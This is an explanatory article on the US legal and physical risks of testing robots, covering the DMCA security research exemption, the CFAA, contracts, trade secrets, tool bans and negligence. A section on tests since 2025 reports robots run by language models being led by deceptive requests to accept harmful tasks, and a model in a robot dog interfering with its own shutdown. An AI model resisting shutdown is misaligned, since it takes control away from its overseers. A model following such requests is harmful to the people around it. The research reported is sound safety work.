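After the decision, a researcher can still make the narrower argument that the ban violates the First Amendment when it stops them from publishing a particular study. But researchers would have to litigate one project at a time and could not be certain of protection before starting work. For most testers, the exemption is still safer, even though it expires.

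### A bill to change who decides

Congress is also considering a change to the institutions that run the rulemaking. The Librarian now appoints and supervises the Register. H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several of the Librarian's powers to the Register, and have the president appoint the Register with the Senate's approval.

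The House passed the bill by voice vote in June 2026 (Mullin, 2026, *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, EFF). If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

EFF opposes the bill because it thinks the change would make the Office more political and remove one of the few checks on it. The bill's supporters present it as a technical reorganization. They could add that someone with this much influence over copyright should answer to elected officials. The president's power to remove the Register is already in dispute in a separate case. In the U.S. Solicitor General's *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025), the government asked the Supreme Court to pause an injunction in that case.

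The most important question for testers is who would adopt exemptions. If the Register gained that power, one official would both write the recommendation and make the final decision. The three-year expiry would then matter more, because a new Register hostile to independent testing could let a protection lapse by declining to renew it. A court could review that decision, but probably not before the exemption expired.

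### Is periodic review worth the trouble?

The best argument for periodic review is the history of the security research exemption. The Office widened it in 2018 and again in 2021, after researchers had used it and regulators had time to adjust. An official who can revisit a decision in three years has less reason to refuse an untested proposal. Congress, by contrast, has left the permanent exemption for security testing in place since 1998, despite the Register's doubts about how much research it covers. A badly drafted permanent rule for robots could last as long.

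Review also gives makers a fair chance to show that circumstances have changed. If companies did begin selling servicing software separately after 2021, the Office should consider how that affects fair use.

The argument against periodic review is that it mostly burdens the people the exemptions protect. Researchers have to return every three years to keep their exemptions, and a manufacturer that loses can oppose them again in the next round. Large companies can pay lawyers to do this indefinitely, while supporters of the security research exemption have relied on a small group of academics and their lawyers, some of whom have been involved since 2015.

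Streamlined renewal answers much of this objection when nobody has new evidence, because the short form takes little work. It also gives researchers about a year's warning that an exemption may not be renewed. It helps less with projects that last longer than three years, because researchers can't know in 2026 whether the exemption will exist in 2031. A longer term, or an automatic extension while the Office considers new evidence, would reduce that risk without ending review. A permanent exemption would remove the expiry date, but only Congress can enact one.

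## Liability that the copyright exemption does not remove

The temporary security research exemption protects testers only from claims under section 1201(a)(1). Someone who meets all of its conditions can still face claims for unauthorized access, breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets or distributing tools that break digital locks. Until 2021, a tester who broke another law could also lose the exemption.

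### When breaking any law forfeited the exemption

The 2015 exemption applied only if breaking the lock did "not violate any applicable law," including the CFAA. Suppose a tester decrypted the software of 40 home robots in a garage whose wiring violated the local electrical code. The wiring might bring a small fine, but under the 2015 text it could also have made all 40 acts of decryption illegal. The robot maker, which had no power to enforce the electrical code, could then have sued for statutory damages of up to $100,000 in total.

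Rapid7 (2021), a security company, campaigned against the clause, citing as examples the electrical code, China's restrictive rules on disclosing flaws, and the CFAA, whose limits are often unclear. The computer scientist J. Alex Halderman testified that a junior researcher had been discouraged from pursuing a project because colleagues worried that it might break some other law and so create liability under section 1201.

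The Justice Department took two rounds of rulemaking to accept the exemption. In a letter to the Copyright Office, the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) called section 1201 "ill-suited" to protecting vehicle safety or the integrity of voting machines. It accepted that the exemption's general reference to other laws did not change what those laws allowed. But it wanted to keep the mention of the CFAA so that researchers would not mistake the exemption for protection against hacking charges.

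By 2021 the department thought a plain warning would work just as well as the clause. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the department now shared the researchers' concern that the clause could turn a minor or accidental violation of an unrelated law into substantial copyright liability, and it also worried about obscure foreign laws. Opponents replied that people might use the exemption as an excuse to break other laws, and that Congress had put a similar condition in section 1201(j), the permanent exemption for security testing. The Register answered that she did not have to copy that exemption's wording.

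Under the current text, research covered by the exemption "may nevertheless incur liability under other applicable laws." A tester who breaks another law now faces that law's penalties but keeps the copyright exemption. A tester who steals the robot would still lose the exemption, because it requires the machine to be lawfully acquired. Section 1201(j) still requires that the research not break other laws, so it is a poor fallback for anyone whose work is legally doubtful.

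### Unauthorized access to computers

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It covers practically any device connected to the internet, including a robot. A first offense of this kind usually carries up to one year in prison, but the maximum rises to five years if, for example, the person acted for private financial gain.

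Testing one's own robot rarely raises this problem, because the owner of a computer ordinarily decides who may access it. The risk is greater when a test reaches the maker's servers or someone else's robot.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that this did not violate the CFAA, because he had permission to access the database even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

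By that reasoning, a robot owner who logs in to an ordinary account and sends deceptive requests to the hosted model does not violate the CFAA just because the maker objects to the purpose. But the Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make part of a computer off-limits, or whether a contract term is enough.

A year earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had concluded in *Sandvig v. Sessions* that violating a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. The case involved academics who wanted to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination by giving false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. The court's reasoning would help someone who uses invented customer profiles to test a hosted robot model for bias, but other courts don't have to follow it.

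Ignoring a direct order to stay away is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A robot maker could close a tester's account and send a similar letter. Opening a new account afterwards is probably not circumvention, as the Register found in 2024, but it could still be unauthorized access under the CFAA.

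#### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy takes most of its definition of such research from the copyright exemption, but it adds research on online services and drops the requirement that the tester lawfully acquire the machine or have the operator's permission. It can therefore cover an uninvited test of the maker's servers.

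Like the exemption, the policy defines research as work on a security flaw or vulnerability, so it may not cover tests for other unsafe behavior. But the department said that violating terms of service alone does not justify federal charges.

The policy still appeared to be in effect in mid-2026, when disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of researchers, recommended it as a model in *Above the Parapets*. But the department can withdraw it without asking Congress, and defendants cannot enforce it. Law professor Orin Kerr explained in infocybersafety's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022) that a defendant cannot get a charge dismissed on the grounds that the work was good-faith research. He also could not think of a CFAA case in which the policy would have made a substantive difference.

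#### Private lawsuits and state laws

Harley Geiger, who later testified for the AI research exemption, stressed in README's *How far can ‘good-faith’ hacking go?* that the policy doesn't stop companies from suing under the CFAA. A company can sue if the access caused it losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count toward that total, so a maker that hires outside experts may reach it quickly. A plaintiff doesn't need to meet the $5,000 threshold if the access injured someone or threatened public safety, which could easily happen if a tester took control of a stranger's robot.

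States have their own computer crime laws, and the federal policy does not bind state prosecutors. *Research Threats*, an archive that disclose.io maintains, describes a case from Missouri. In October 2021 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* told the state that one of its websites was exposing teachers' personal information, and waited to publish until the state had time to protect the data. Governor Mike Parson still called for a criminal investigation.

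The Missouri statute covers anyone who accesses a computer without reasonable grounds to believe they are authorized and "intentionally examines information about another person." The reporter, Josh Renaud, waited four months before the county prosecutor decided not to charge him. A robot tester could face a similar accusation after opening a stranger's floor plan to confirm a flaw.

### Contracts and closed accounts

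The researchers interviewed for *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) named contract law far more often than any other source of legal risk, including hacking laws. A robot's terms of use can forbid reverse engineering, security testing, or opening a second account.

Courts can enforce such bans even when copyright law would allow the work. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a ban on reverse engineering that was part of the license that came with the software. The majority reasoned that people can give up, by contract, a freedom that copyright law leaves them. One judge dissented, arguing that such licenses could let companies rewrite the limits of copyright for every customer.

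A contract binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who buys a used robot and reads its memory chips without ever opening the app has a good argument that they never accepted the maker's terms. But a robot that needs an account may do very little until its owner accepts the terms, so this argument is more useful for studying software than for running physical trials.

A ban on publishing may be easier to challenge. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard consumer contracts that stop people from publishing reviews or "performance assessments" of a product. A home robot owner who reports that the machine drops one glass in twenty has a strong claim to that protection. The act does not void a ban on reverse engineering, and it allows companies to protect trade secrets.

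A breach of contract claim usually carries less financial risk than a claim under section 1201, because the maker generally has to prove its losses and cannot claim a fixed sum per robot. The maker can also ask for an injunction. Under the 2015 exemption, it might have argued that a tester who breached the contract also lost the exemption, but the 2021 change removed that argument.

The maker may be able to deter testing without going to court. If a robot depends on a hosted model to plan its movements, closing the owner's account can make an expensive machine nearly useless. A laboratory with a spare robot can accept that risk more easily than a disabled owner who needs the robot every day, yet that owner may be the first to notice that the robot behaves dangerously.

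### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a robot's AI model could qualify, since competitors would want them and the maker may encrypt them. Trade secret law doesn't require a human author, so it can protect the weights even if copyright does not.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 forbids acquiring trade secrets by "improper means," such as theft or bribery, but excludes reverse engineering from that term. A tester who buys a robot and works out how its grip controller functions ordinarily does not violate the Act by doing so.

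A contract can weaken this protection. Texas law, for example, treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret "unless prohibited," so a ban on it in the robot's terms could support a trade secret claim as well as a contract claim. A tester who gets the files from one of the maker's employees is in a worse position, because the employee probably had a duty to keep them secret.

The source of a tester's information can decide whether a court allows its publication. In 2013 Volkswagen obtained a temporary injunction from an English court against Flavio Garcia and two other computer scientists, who had found weaknesses in a widely used car anti-theft system. The injunction barred them from publishing the system's secret algorithm, which they had learned from software sold on the internet. They argued that whoever wrote the software could have lawfully reverse-engineered a chip,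 but the judge thought the software's origin was more suspicious than that. Their paper was published in 2015 with one sentence removed.

Liability also depends on what the tester publishes. Explaining how a printed sign confuses a robot reveals much less than publishing the robot's model weights would. US law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A tester who found code for cheating on a safety test, like the code in Volkswagen's diesel cars, could use that protection to show the code to a regulator, but not to post it online.

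### Sharing tools and hiring help

Section 1201 has two bans on trafficking in tools. Section 1201(a)(2) covers tools for getting past access controls, and section 1201(b) covers tools for getting past copy controls. Both apply to services as well as products. A tool violates the ban if it meets any one of three tests:

- Someone designed or produced it primarily for getting past the lock.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from getting past the lock.
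- Someone markets it for getting past the lock.

The Librarian of Congress cannot lift the bans on supplying tools that break digital locks. Under the statute, quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2021), no exemption from the rulemaking "may be used as a defense" in a suit under any other copyright provision. A tester may therefore have permission to break a lock but not to give anyone else the program that breaks it. The permanent exemption for security testing allows some tools, but only for tests that meet its narrow conditions.

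Testers usually have to write such a program before they can use it, but the statute forbids people to "manufacture" these tools. Read literally, this ban would make the exemption almost useless to anyone who needs such a program to break a lock. Testers can argue that the word covers only manufacturing for distribution, because it appears in a list that ends with "or otherwise traffic in." That reading seems better, but the text is ambiguous.

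Much of what robot testers want to share is not a circumvention tool at all.

| What the tester shares | Is it likely to violate the trafficking bans? | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| A written account of a flaw | No, unless it amounts to working instructions for breaking the lock | Defamation or trade secret claims |
| A printable sign that confuses the robot's camera | No, because it unlocks nothing | People might misuse it |
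| Software that measures grip force during trials | No | Few |
| A program that decrypts the control software | Yes | Criminal charges if the tester sells it |
| A decrypted copy of the AI model | Probably not, since it is a copy and not a tool | Copyright or trade secret claims |

Sharing a program can be illegal even when it is presented as research. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a magazine from posting or linking to a program for decrypting DVDs. The court accepted that computer code can be speech but held that Congress could restrict what the program did. A robotics lab that posts its decryption program alongside a paper would face the same argument.

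This makes it harder to check research on robots. If one university publishes a flaw but withholds its decryption program, a second university has to break the lock again before it can confirm the result. The first university could publish everything else, but breaking the lock may be the most difficult step.

Apple's lawsuit against Corellium shows how the bans can affect businesses that help testers. Corellium sells virtual iPhones, which researchers can examine without a physical phone. In December 2020, a federal district court ruled that Corellium's use of Apple's operating system was fair use, but let Apple pursue its claims about circumvention tools. The companies settled in 2021, so the court never decided those claims. A company that offered virtual copies of a popular home robot could face a similar lawsuit, even if all its customers were doing research that the exemption protects.

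The law is also unclear about hiring outside help. A university's own employees can break a lock as part of its research, and it would be strange to call that trafficking. An outside firm that advertises decryption to any lab that will pay looks much more like a provider of a forbidden service. In 2024, the Register declined to resolve a similar question about vehicle data. The risk is greatest for small groups without their own specialists.

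The Justice Department told the Copyright Office in 2018 that it had brought criminal cases under the trafficking bans over chips that defeat the locks on video game consoles. Those cases involved willful violations for profit, which makes them similar to a consultant selling a program for testing robots, but not to someone sharing one for free.

### An owner who reached other people's robot vacuums

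An incident in February 2026 involved several of these risks. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he was using an AI coding assistant to reverse-engineer the robot when he unexpectedly gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums.

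TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* reported that the exposed data included floor plans and live video. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* gave the number of robots as 7,000 in its headline but also quoted a social media post that put the total above 10,000.

DJI's system did not properly limit which robots each user could reach, although the encryption worked properly. DJI learned of the flaw and had fixed it by February 11, but DroneXL (2026) reported six days later that another vulnerability remained.

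Azdoufal lives in Barcelona, so US law might not apply to him. But suppose an owner in California did the same thing. If they had to break a lock on their own vacuum to connect the controller, the security research exemption probably wouldn't cover it, because they wanted a new way to steer the vacuum and weren't looking for a flaw. If they were testing the vacuum's security, the exemption could cover breaking that lock. It would not cover breaking locks on strangers' vacuums, which they hadn't acquired or received permission to test.

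The owner's first contact with other people's machines is the easiest part to defend under the CFAA, because liability requires intentional access and the owner expected to reach only one robot. The owner could also argue that, under *Van Buren*, nothing was off-limits on a server that gave every user access to everything.

The opposing argument is that each vacuum is a computer whose owner never agreed to give a stranger access. Anyone would understand that a camera in another person's living room is private, even if the maker forgot to protect it. This seems the stronger argument once the user knows that the robots belong to other people, because any further access is deliberate.

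An earlier prosecution suggests that the lack of a password on a server is not a reliable defense. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and an associate collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from an AT&T server that did not require a password. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The case is a limited guide to how courts would treat a tester today, because Auernheimer had shared the addresses with a journalist and the case came before both *Van Buren* and the 2022 charging policy.

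The charging policy would probably help a vacuum owner who stopped at the first sign of other people's data and reported the problem. It would help less if the owner opened hundreds of video feeds to see how many worked, because it requires testers to design their work to avoid harm. Listening to conversations through the microphones could also violate federal wiretap law, which the policy does not cover.

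A tester who suspects this kind of flaw can avoid most of these risks by registering two robots of their own to separate accounts and checking whether one account can reach the other's robot. This test can prove the flaw exists without exposing anyone else's home. It can't show how many customers are affected, but the maker can work that out from its own records.

A maker's invitation to report flaws doesn't always protect the researcher who accepts it, because the maker may still consider legal action. In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre told DJI that it had exposed keys that gave access to customer data, and the company offered him $30,000 through its new bounty program. He turned the money down because he thought the program's terms restricted him too much, and DJI had sent him a letter that raised the possibility of a CFAA claim.

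### How often researchers face legal threats

*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on legal threats. It draws on interviews with 36 researchers in the United States or the United Kingdom who had experience of legal risk, and with eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together helped thousands of researchers. The 36 researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews totaled 54 hours and took place between November 2024 and January 2026.

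Researchers described abandoning projects, withholding results and avoiding whole subjects. Some kept quiet about flaws because they feared the consequences of reporting them. Withholding this information leaves users exposed and makes the researcher a target for people who want to buy or steal it. Three researchers said that someone had offered them "life-changing money" for unreported flaws and their silence.

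After contracts, the researchers most often mentioned the CFAA, then the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which includes section 1201. Defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud came next. Some said the security research exemption did not always remove their concerns. Fraud can become an issue when researchers use false names or invented profiles. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) examines this problem in detail. Xiao and Sellars also think that the risks under the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service have become better understood and, in some respects, considerably smaller.

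The interviews are strong evidence that legal risk has stopped some valuable work, because the people who gave it up explained why. The interviews can't show how common this is, because Park and Thomas chose people who had already experienced legal risk. Their sample would contain many such stories even if most researchers never had a problem. Pisaniello and colleagues say that the study is qualitative and that its data don't support numerical comparisons.

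In *Under Pressure*, the journalists Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, recruited through websites and social media. About half of each group had received a legal threat. Of those threatened, 69% had received a formal demand or letter, but only 8% reported a lawsuit. Most did not change or retract their work, although 44% of all respondents said that fear of legal or criminal threats had affected what they did.

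These figures may also not generalize well. People who had received threats may have been more likely to respond, while people who had left the field because of the law may never have seen the survey. Some respondents investigate criminal gangs, work that has little in common with taking apart a robot. Still, the survey suggests that makers threaten to sue much more often than they sue, so counting court cases would miss most of the pressure on researchers.

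An older survey suggests that legal language alone can discourage people from reporting flaws. During the rulemaking that ended in 2021, HackerOne, which sells programs for reporting flaws, told the Copyright Office that about two-thirds of the hackers it surveyed had found flaws and not reported them. About half blamed threatening legal language on the affected company's website. HackerOne has a commercial interest in showing that companies need better reporting programs, but the result fits what researchers told Park and Thomas.

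The *Research Threats* archive lists 75 confirmed incidents as of July 2026. In one, a Polish repair company hired the security group Dragon Sector to find out why trains made by Newag would not start after servicing. The researchers reported that the trains' software contained locks that disabled them in competitors' workshops. Newag denied this and sued the researchers twice in 2024, first for copyright infringement and unfair competition, then for defamation and unfair competition. Both cases were still pending in May 2025.

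The archive shows that people who test machines do receive threats, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out threats that researchers kept private and doesn't count projects that went smoothly. None of this research measures the risk for robot testers in particular or compares how many projects researchers abandoned before and after the 2021 change. That comparison would help show how much the exemption's wording affects researchers' decisions.

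## Physical danger during tests

The security research exemption requires testers to work "in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public." Most software testers can meet this condition easily, since taking apart a router on a desk endangers nobody. The condition is harder to meet when testing a robot, because it can fall on someone and some of its flaws appear only when it moves.

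### From a "controlled environment" to a safe one

The 2015 text required a "controlled environment" and barred research on medical devices that patients were using or would use. In 2018 Felten and Halderman asked the Office to remove the "controlled environment" condition. They said it was unclear whether the condition allowed work outside a laboratory, and that this uncertainty often led them to avoid necessary research. Some field studies need uncontrolled surroundings, for example to learn how a building's control system behaves in a real building.

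Carmakers and election companies objected that some of the same researchers had ruled out live testing three years earlier. Consumers Union supported other parts of the petition but wanted any change to the condition to be narrow. BSA thought the condition needed no change because it already allowed careful work outside a laboratory. The Justice Department's computer crime section, CCIPS, noted that real-world testing is sometimes the best way to reduce the risk of harm.

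The Acting Register deleted the word "controlled" and kept the rest. The U.S. Copyright Office called this "a technical clarification, rather than a substantive change," because the 2015 rule had never required a laboratory. The restriction on patient use was part of the list of permitted devices, so the Librarian removed it along with the list.

| Test | 2015 text | Text since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
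| A walking robot in a house | Doubtful, because a house might not count as "controlled" | Allowed if the tester keeps people out of the robot's reach |
| A car that the tester disables in traffic | Not allowed | Almost certainly not allowed |
| An insulin pump on a workbench | Allowed only if no patient uses the pump or ever will | Allowed, even if a patient uses the pump again later |
| An insulin pump attached to a patient | Not allowed | Very unlikely to be allowed |

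### How much caution is enough?

A duty to avoid "any harm," read literally, would rule out most tests of moving machines. CCIPS suggested a more practical standard, "reasonable consideration for risks of harm," and the Acting Register relied on its advice when she changed the wording. The word "designed" also helps testers because it puts the focus on how they set up the test, so an accident despite good precautions shouldn't by itself disqualify them from the exemption.

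Walking robots need unusual precautions because cutting the power, which stops many machines safely, makes a two-legged robot fall over. A careful tester would hang the robot from an overhead tether, clear the floor around it and keep a remote stop switch at hand. A tether still leaves the limbs free, and videos from 2025 show humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree thrashing on their tethers with people standing close by. A tester checking whether a robot notices a crouching child should use a dummy.

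The case is harder when a car owner decrypts the driving software at home, then drives normally while a laptop records what the software detects. The recording adds almost no danger, but the car is on a public road. In 2018 the researchers told the Copyright Office that they would not test "on a vehicle on a public road," and the Acting Register based her fair use analysis on that promise. A carmaker could cite the promise against the owner. The owner can answer that the regulation doesn't mention roads and that the recording doesn't change how the car drives. That answer seems stronger, as long as the software is unaltered and the driver is paying attention.

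An insulin pump can cause harm after a test is over. A researcher with diabetes can now test a pump off the body and put it back on later. If the test altered the software in a way that affects the dose, the pump may then harm the researcher. The present wording might not prevent this, whereas the 2015 text did by barring the researcher from wearing a pump again after testing it.

It is also unclear which part of a project has to be safe. The Federal Register text defines research as "accessing a computer program" for testing, "where such activity is carried out" in a safe environment. "Such activity" could mean only the access or all of the testing. Suppose a tester decrypts a robot's software on a workbench and a month later runs a reckless trial in a crowded park. The decryption is still exempt if the phrase covers only the access, but the trial could make it illegal if the phrase covers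 the whole project. The wider reading fits the Register's aim of protecting the public, but the narrower one fits section 1201, which prohibits bypassing the software's protection, not what the tester does afterward.

### The Jeep on the highway

The best-known dangerous test took place in July 2015, three months before the Librarian adopted the exemption. Charlie Miller, who had testified for it, and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* reporter who had agreed to the demonstration, was driving it near St. Louis. The drivers around him had not agreed to take part.

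The researchers switched on the Jeep's radio and air conditioning from miles away, then cut its transmission on Interstate 64. Fortune (2015) reported that a semi-trailer bore down on the Jeep as it slowed and that Greenberg had to leave the highway. In the account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015), Greenberg restarted the car and continued the experiment in an empty lot.

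Hackett (2015) reports in *Wired Jeep hack* that critics called the highway test irresponsible. Miller said the team had made it as safe as they could, and the security researcher Robert Graham argued that the risk was small and the benefits very large. Hackett replied that a parking lot or test track would have been safer. Graham may have been right that the benefits outweighed the risk, but strangers bore part of that risk, and the researchers could have shown the same flaw without endangering them. The highway test would almost certainly fail the condition as currently worded, while the tests in the empty lot could meet it.

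The researchers later moved their tests to more remote places, which protected bystanders but not the people in the car. According to Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking*, they turned the steering wheel 90 degrees while the Jeep was traveling at 60 miles an hour, and another test on a remote road left the Jeep in a muddy ditch.

The maker, Fiat Chrysler, already knew about the problem. In *RA3/4 Improved Vehicle Security Protection* (2015), its chronology for the regulator, FCA US wrote that an outside firm's test had identified a potential vulnerability in January 2014 and that the radio's supplier immediately began work on improvements. Miller said that he and Valasek had told the company about the flaw in October, nine months before the demonstration, according to Fox News' *Hackers remotely cut Jeep Cherokee's engine*. By the time *Wired* published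 its article, Fiat Chrysler was offering a software update, but owners had to install it from a memory stick or visit a dealer.

*Wired* published its article on July 21, 2015. The next day the cellular provider closed the opening remotely, according to *ODI Resume* (2015), a case file from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On July 23 the automaker reported a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles. The publicity probably sped up the response, but the highway test may not have been needed to get that effect. The researchers had given NHTSA a written report on July 20, and a demonstration on a closed track might have drawn enough attention.

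NHTSA's file listed no complaints, crashes or injuries. FCA US said in its *Statement* (2015) that it knew of no injuries from the flaw and no accidents apart from the demonstration. It added that "no defect has been found," although NHTSA's file described the recall as covering a "software security defect." In January 2016 NHTSA said the recall had fixed the vulnerability. Claims Journal (2016) reported that fears that the problem extended to other makers' cars appeared unfounded.

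### Insulin pumps that could not be updated

Without involving a patient, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts found that someone nearby could send unauthorized, potentially deadly commands to Medtronic's older MiniMed insulin pumps. Medtronic warned users in 2018, but it couldn't fix the pumps with a software update. The researchers then built a phone app that could make a pump give too much insulin or withhold it, and they showed the app to FDA officials in June 2019.

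Later that month Medtronic recalled the pumps and offered patients replacements. The FDA said about 4,000 people in the United States might be using them, and it knew of no confirmed injuries from the flaw. The case supports the distinction the FDA drew in 2015 between bench tests and clinical use, because testing a pump that nobody was wearing was enough to prove the danger.

Removing the flaw also had a drawback for some patients, who had sought out these pumps because the flaw let them connect homemade software that adjusted their insulin automatically.

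### Tests of robots since 2025

Security researchers can often study a robot without letting it walk. In 2025 a team led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid. The team partly broke the encryption on the robot's configuration files and found that it was sending data about itself to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. Reading files poses no physical danger, though breaking their encryption could raise a section 1201 question in the United States.

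In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, the researcher who had turned down DJI's bounty, published a more serious flaw in two of Unitree's four-legged robots and two of its humanoids. An attacker within wireless range could take full control of a robot and use it to attack other robots nearby. The researchers said they contacted Unitree in May and the company stopped replying in July. After they published, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems users had found and would send updates.

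Tests of a robot's AI model are more likely to involve movement. In work presented in 2025, Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used deceptive requests on three systems run by language models: a simulated self-driving car, a wheeled robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. All three accepted every harmful task the team tried, such as carrying a pretend bomb. The team told the robots' makers and leading AI companies about its findings before publishing.

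A vision-language-action model turns camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. In another 2025 study, Taowen Wang and colleagues showed that altered images could cut such a model's success at simulated tasks by up to 100% and could also disrupt a physical robot arm. This kind of failure isn't always dangerous, since an arm that misses a cup may not have come near anyone.

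In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, put a language model in charge of a robot dog and had a person press a button to shut it down. The model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they show that the behavior can occur in a real machine. No outsider attacked the robot, so a maker could argue that research on this behavior isn't security research.

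None of these teams reported an injury. That is encouraging but limited evidence that such tests are safe, because the teams used simulations, stationary machines or fairly small robots, and researchers have little reason to publish near misses. A full-size humanoid is more dangerous. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, alleged in a lawsuit that the company's humanoids were strong enough to fracture a human skull. The company disputed his claims.

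### Which dangers the exemption addresses

The Jeep case involved three dangers. The test endangered Greenberg and nearby drivers for a few minutes. Publishing the results could have revealed the flaw to criminals before every owner had installed the update. The flaw also left vehicles vulnerable to attack for the 18 months before the recall.

The harm-avoidance condition covers only the danger of the test itself. A separate condition covers publication, requiring testers to use their findings "primarily" to promote security or safety. No condition covers flaws that nobody finds or fixes, because an exemption that permits research can't require a maker to act on the results.

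Interpreting the safety condition too strictly could leave more flaws undiscovered. If a delivery robot malfunctions only in crowds, a test in an empty room won't reveal the problem. The tester could use dummies, or volunteers behind a barrier, but neither fully reproduces a busy sidewalk. A rule that forbade anything resembling a crowd would protect people near the test but leave the flaw in place to endanger people who encounter the robot later.

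In 2015, the Department of Transportation worried that researchers might overlook the safety consequences of their work, and the highway test is good evidence that they might. The department's worry about slow repairs was only partly justified, because the cellular provider blocked remote attacks on the Jeeps without waiting for owners and dealers. Such blocking may work for robots that connect through the maker's servers, but not for a flaw that an attacker can exploit from across the room.

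The FDA feared that regulators would not be able to tell honest researchers from malicious ones. Rios and Butts made it easier to tell that they were honest by bringing their work to the agency, which an attacker wouldn't do. The EPA's concern about emissions controls had little to do with injuries during tests.

In 2018 carmakers still warned about experiments on public roads, but the U.S. Copyright Office summarized their objections as warnings about what could happen, not reports of accidents. The Acting Register found that the concerns behind the 2015 delay were no longer "present on the current record." That record was short because the exemption for cars and medical devices had been in effect for less than two years.

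### If a test hurts someone

A tester who meets every condition of the exemption can still have to pay an injured person, usually under state law.

An injured bystander would usually sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the tester owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care and thereby caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand offered a well-known way to think about reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

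B < P × L

Suppose a barrier and a remote stop switch cost $600 and would prevent a 1% chance of a $150,000 injury. The expected loss is $1,500, which is more than the precautions cost, so a tester who omits them is negligent under a formula that compares the two amounts. Courts rarely have such exact numbers. Juries usually decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and published safety standards for robots can help them.

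A volunteer who understands the danger and signs a waiver may lose some or all of their claim, depending on the state. Greenberg might have faced that problem if the Jeep had crashed, but the truck driver, who had not agreed to the test, would not have.

A tester who failed the copyright condition wouldn't automatically be negligent. Courts sometimes treat breaking a safety law as proof of negligence, but usually only if legislators meant the law to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, so an injured bystander would probably still have to prove that the tester was careless.

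The bystander could also sue the robot's maker under product liability law, which in most states makes commercial sellers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. The maker would probably blame the tester for altering the robot or provoking the accident. That argument is strong if the tester removed a speed limit from the motor software, but weaker if the tester only spoke to the robot, because a maker should expect people to give a home robot foolish or deceptive orders. A jury could hold both the maker and the tester responsible and divide the damages between them.

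Resale creates a longer-lasting risk. For example, a university lab might remove a robot's force limit for an experiment, forget to restore it and sell the robot online. A year later, the robot could crush the buyer's hand. Strict product liability generally applies only to people in the business of selling such products, so it probably would not apply to a lab that sells one used robot, but it might apply to a company that regularly tests, refurbishes and resells robots.

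The lab could still be liable for negligence, because it knew about the software change and neither reversed it nor warned the buyer. Restoring the original software removes the danger the lab created, but it may also bring back the flaw the lab found. If no fix exists for that flaw, the lab should tell the buyer about it or scrap the robot.

### What regulators require of makers

A tester's report protects the public only if the maker acts on it. US law on whether the maker must act differs for cars, medical devices and consumer products.

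Carmakers must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists, and must fix it for free. The Jeep recall shows that these rules can cover a security flaw. But a maker can take a long time to decide whether a flaw is a safety defect, and Fiat Chrysler still denied having found one when it announced the recall. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance, last updated in 2022, encourages makers to accept reports from outside researchers but does not require it. Companies that operate self-driving cars must also report certain crashes, but this duty does not cover a flaw that has not yet caused one.

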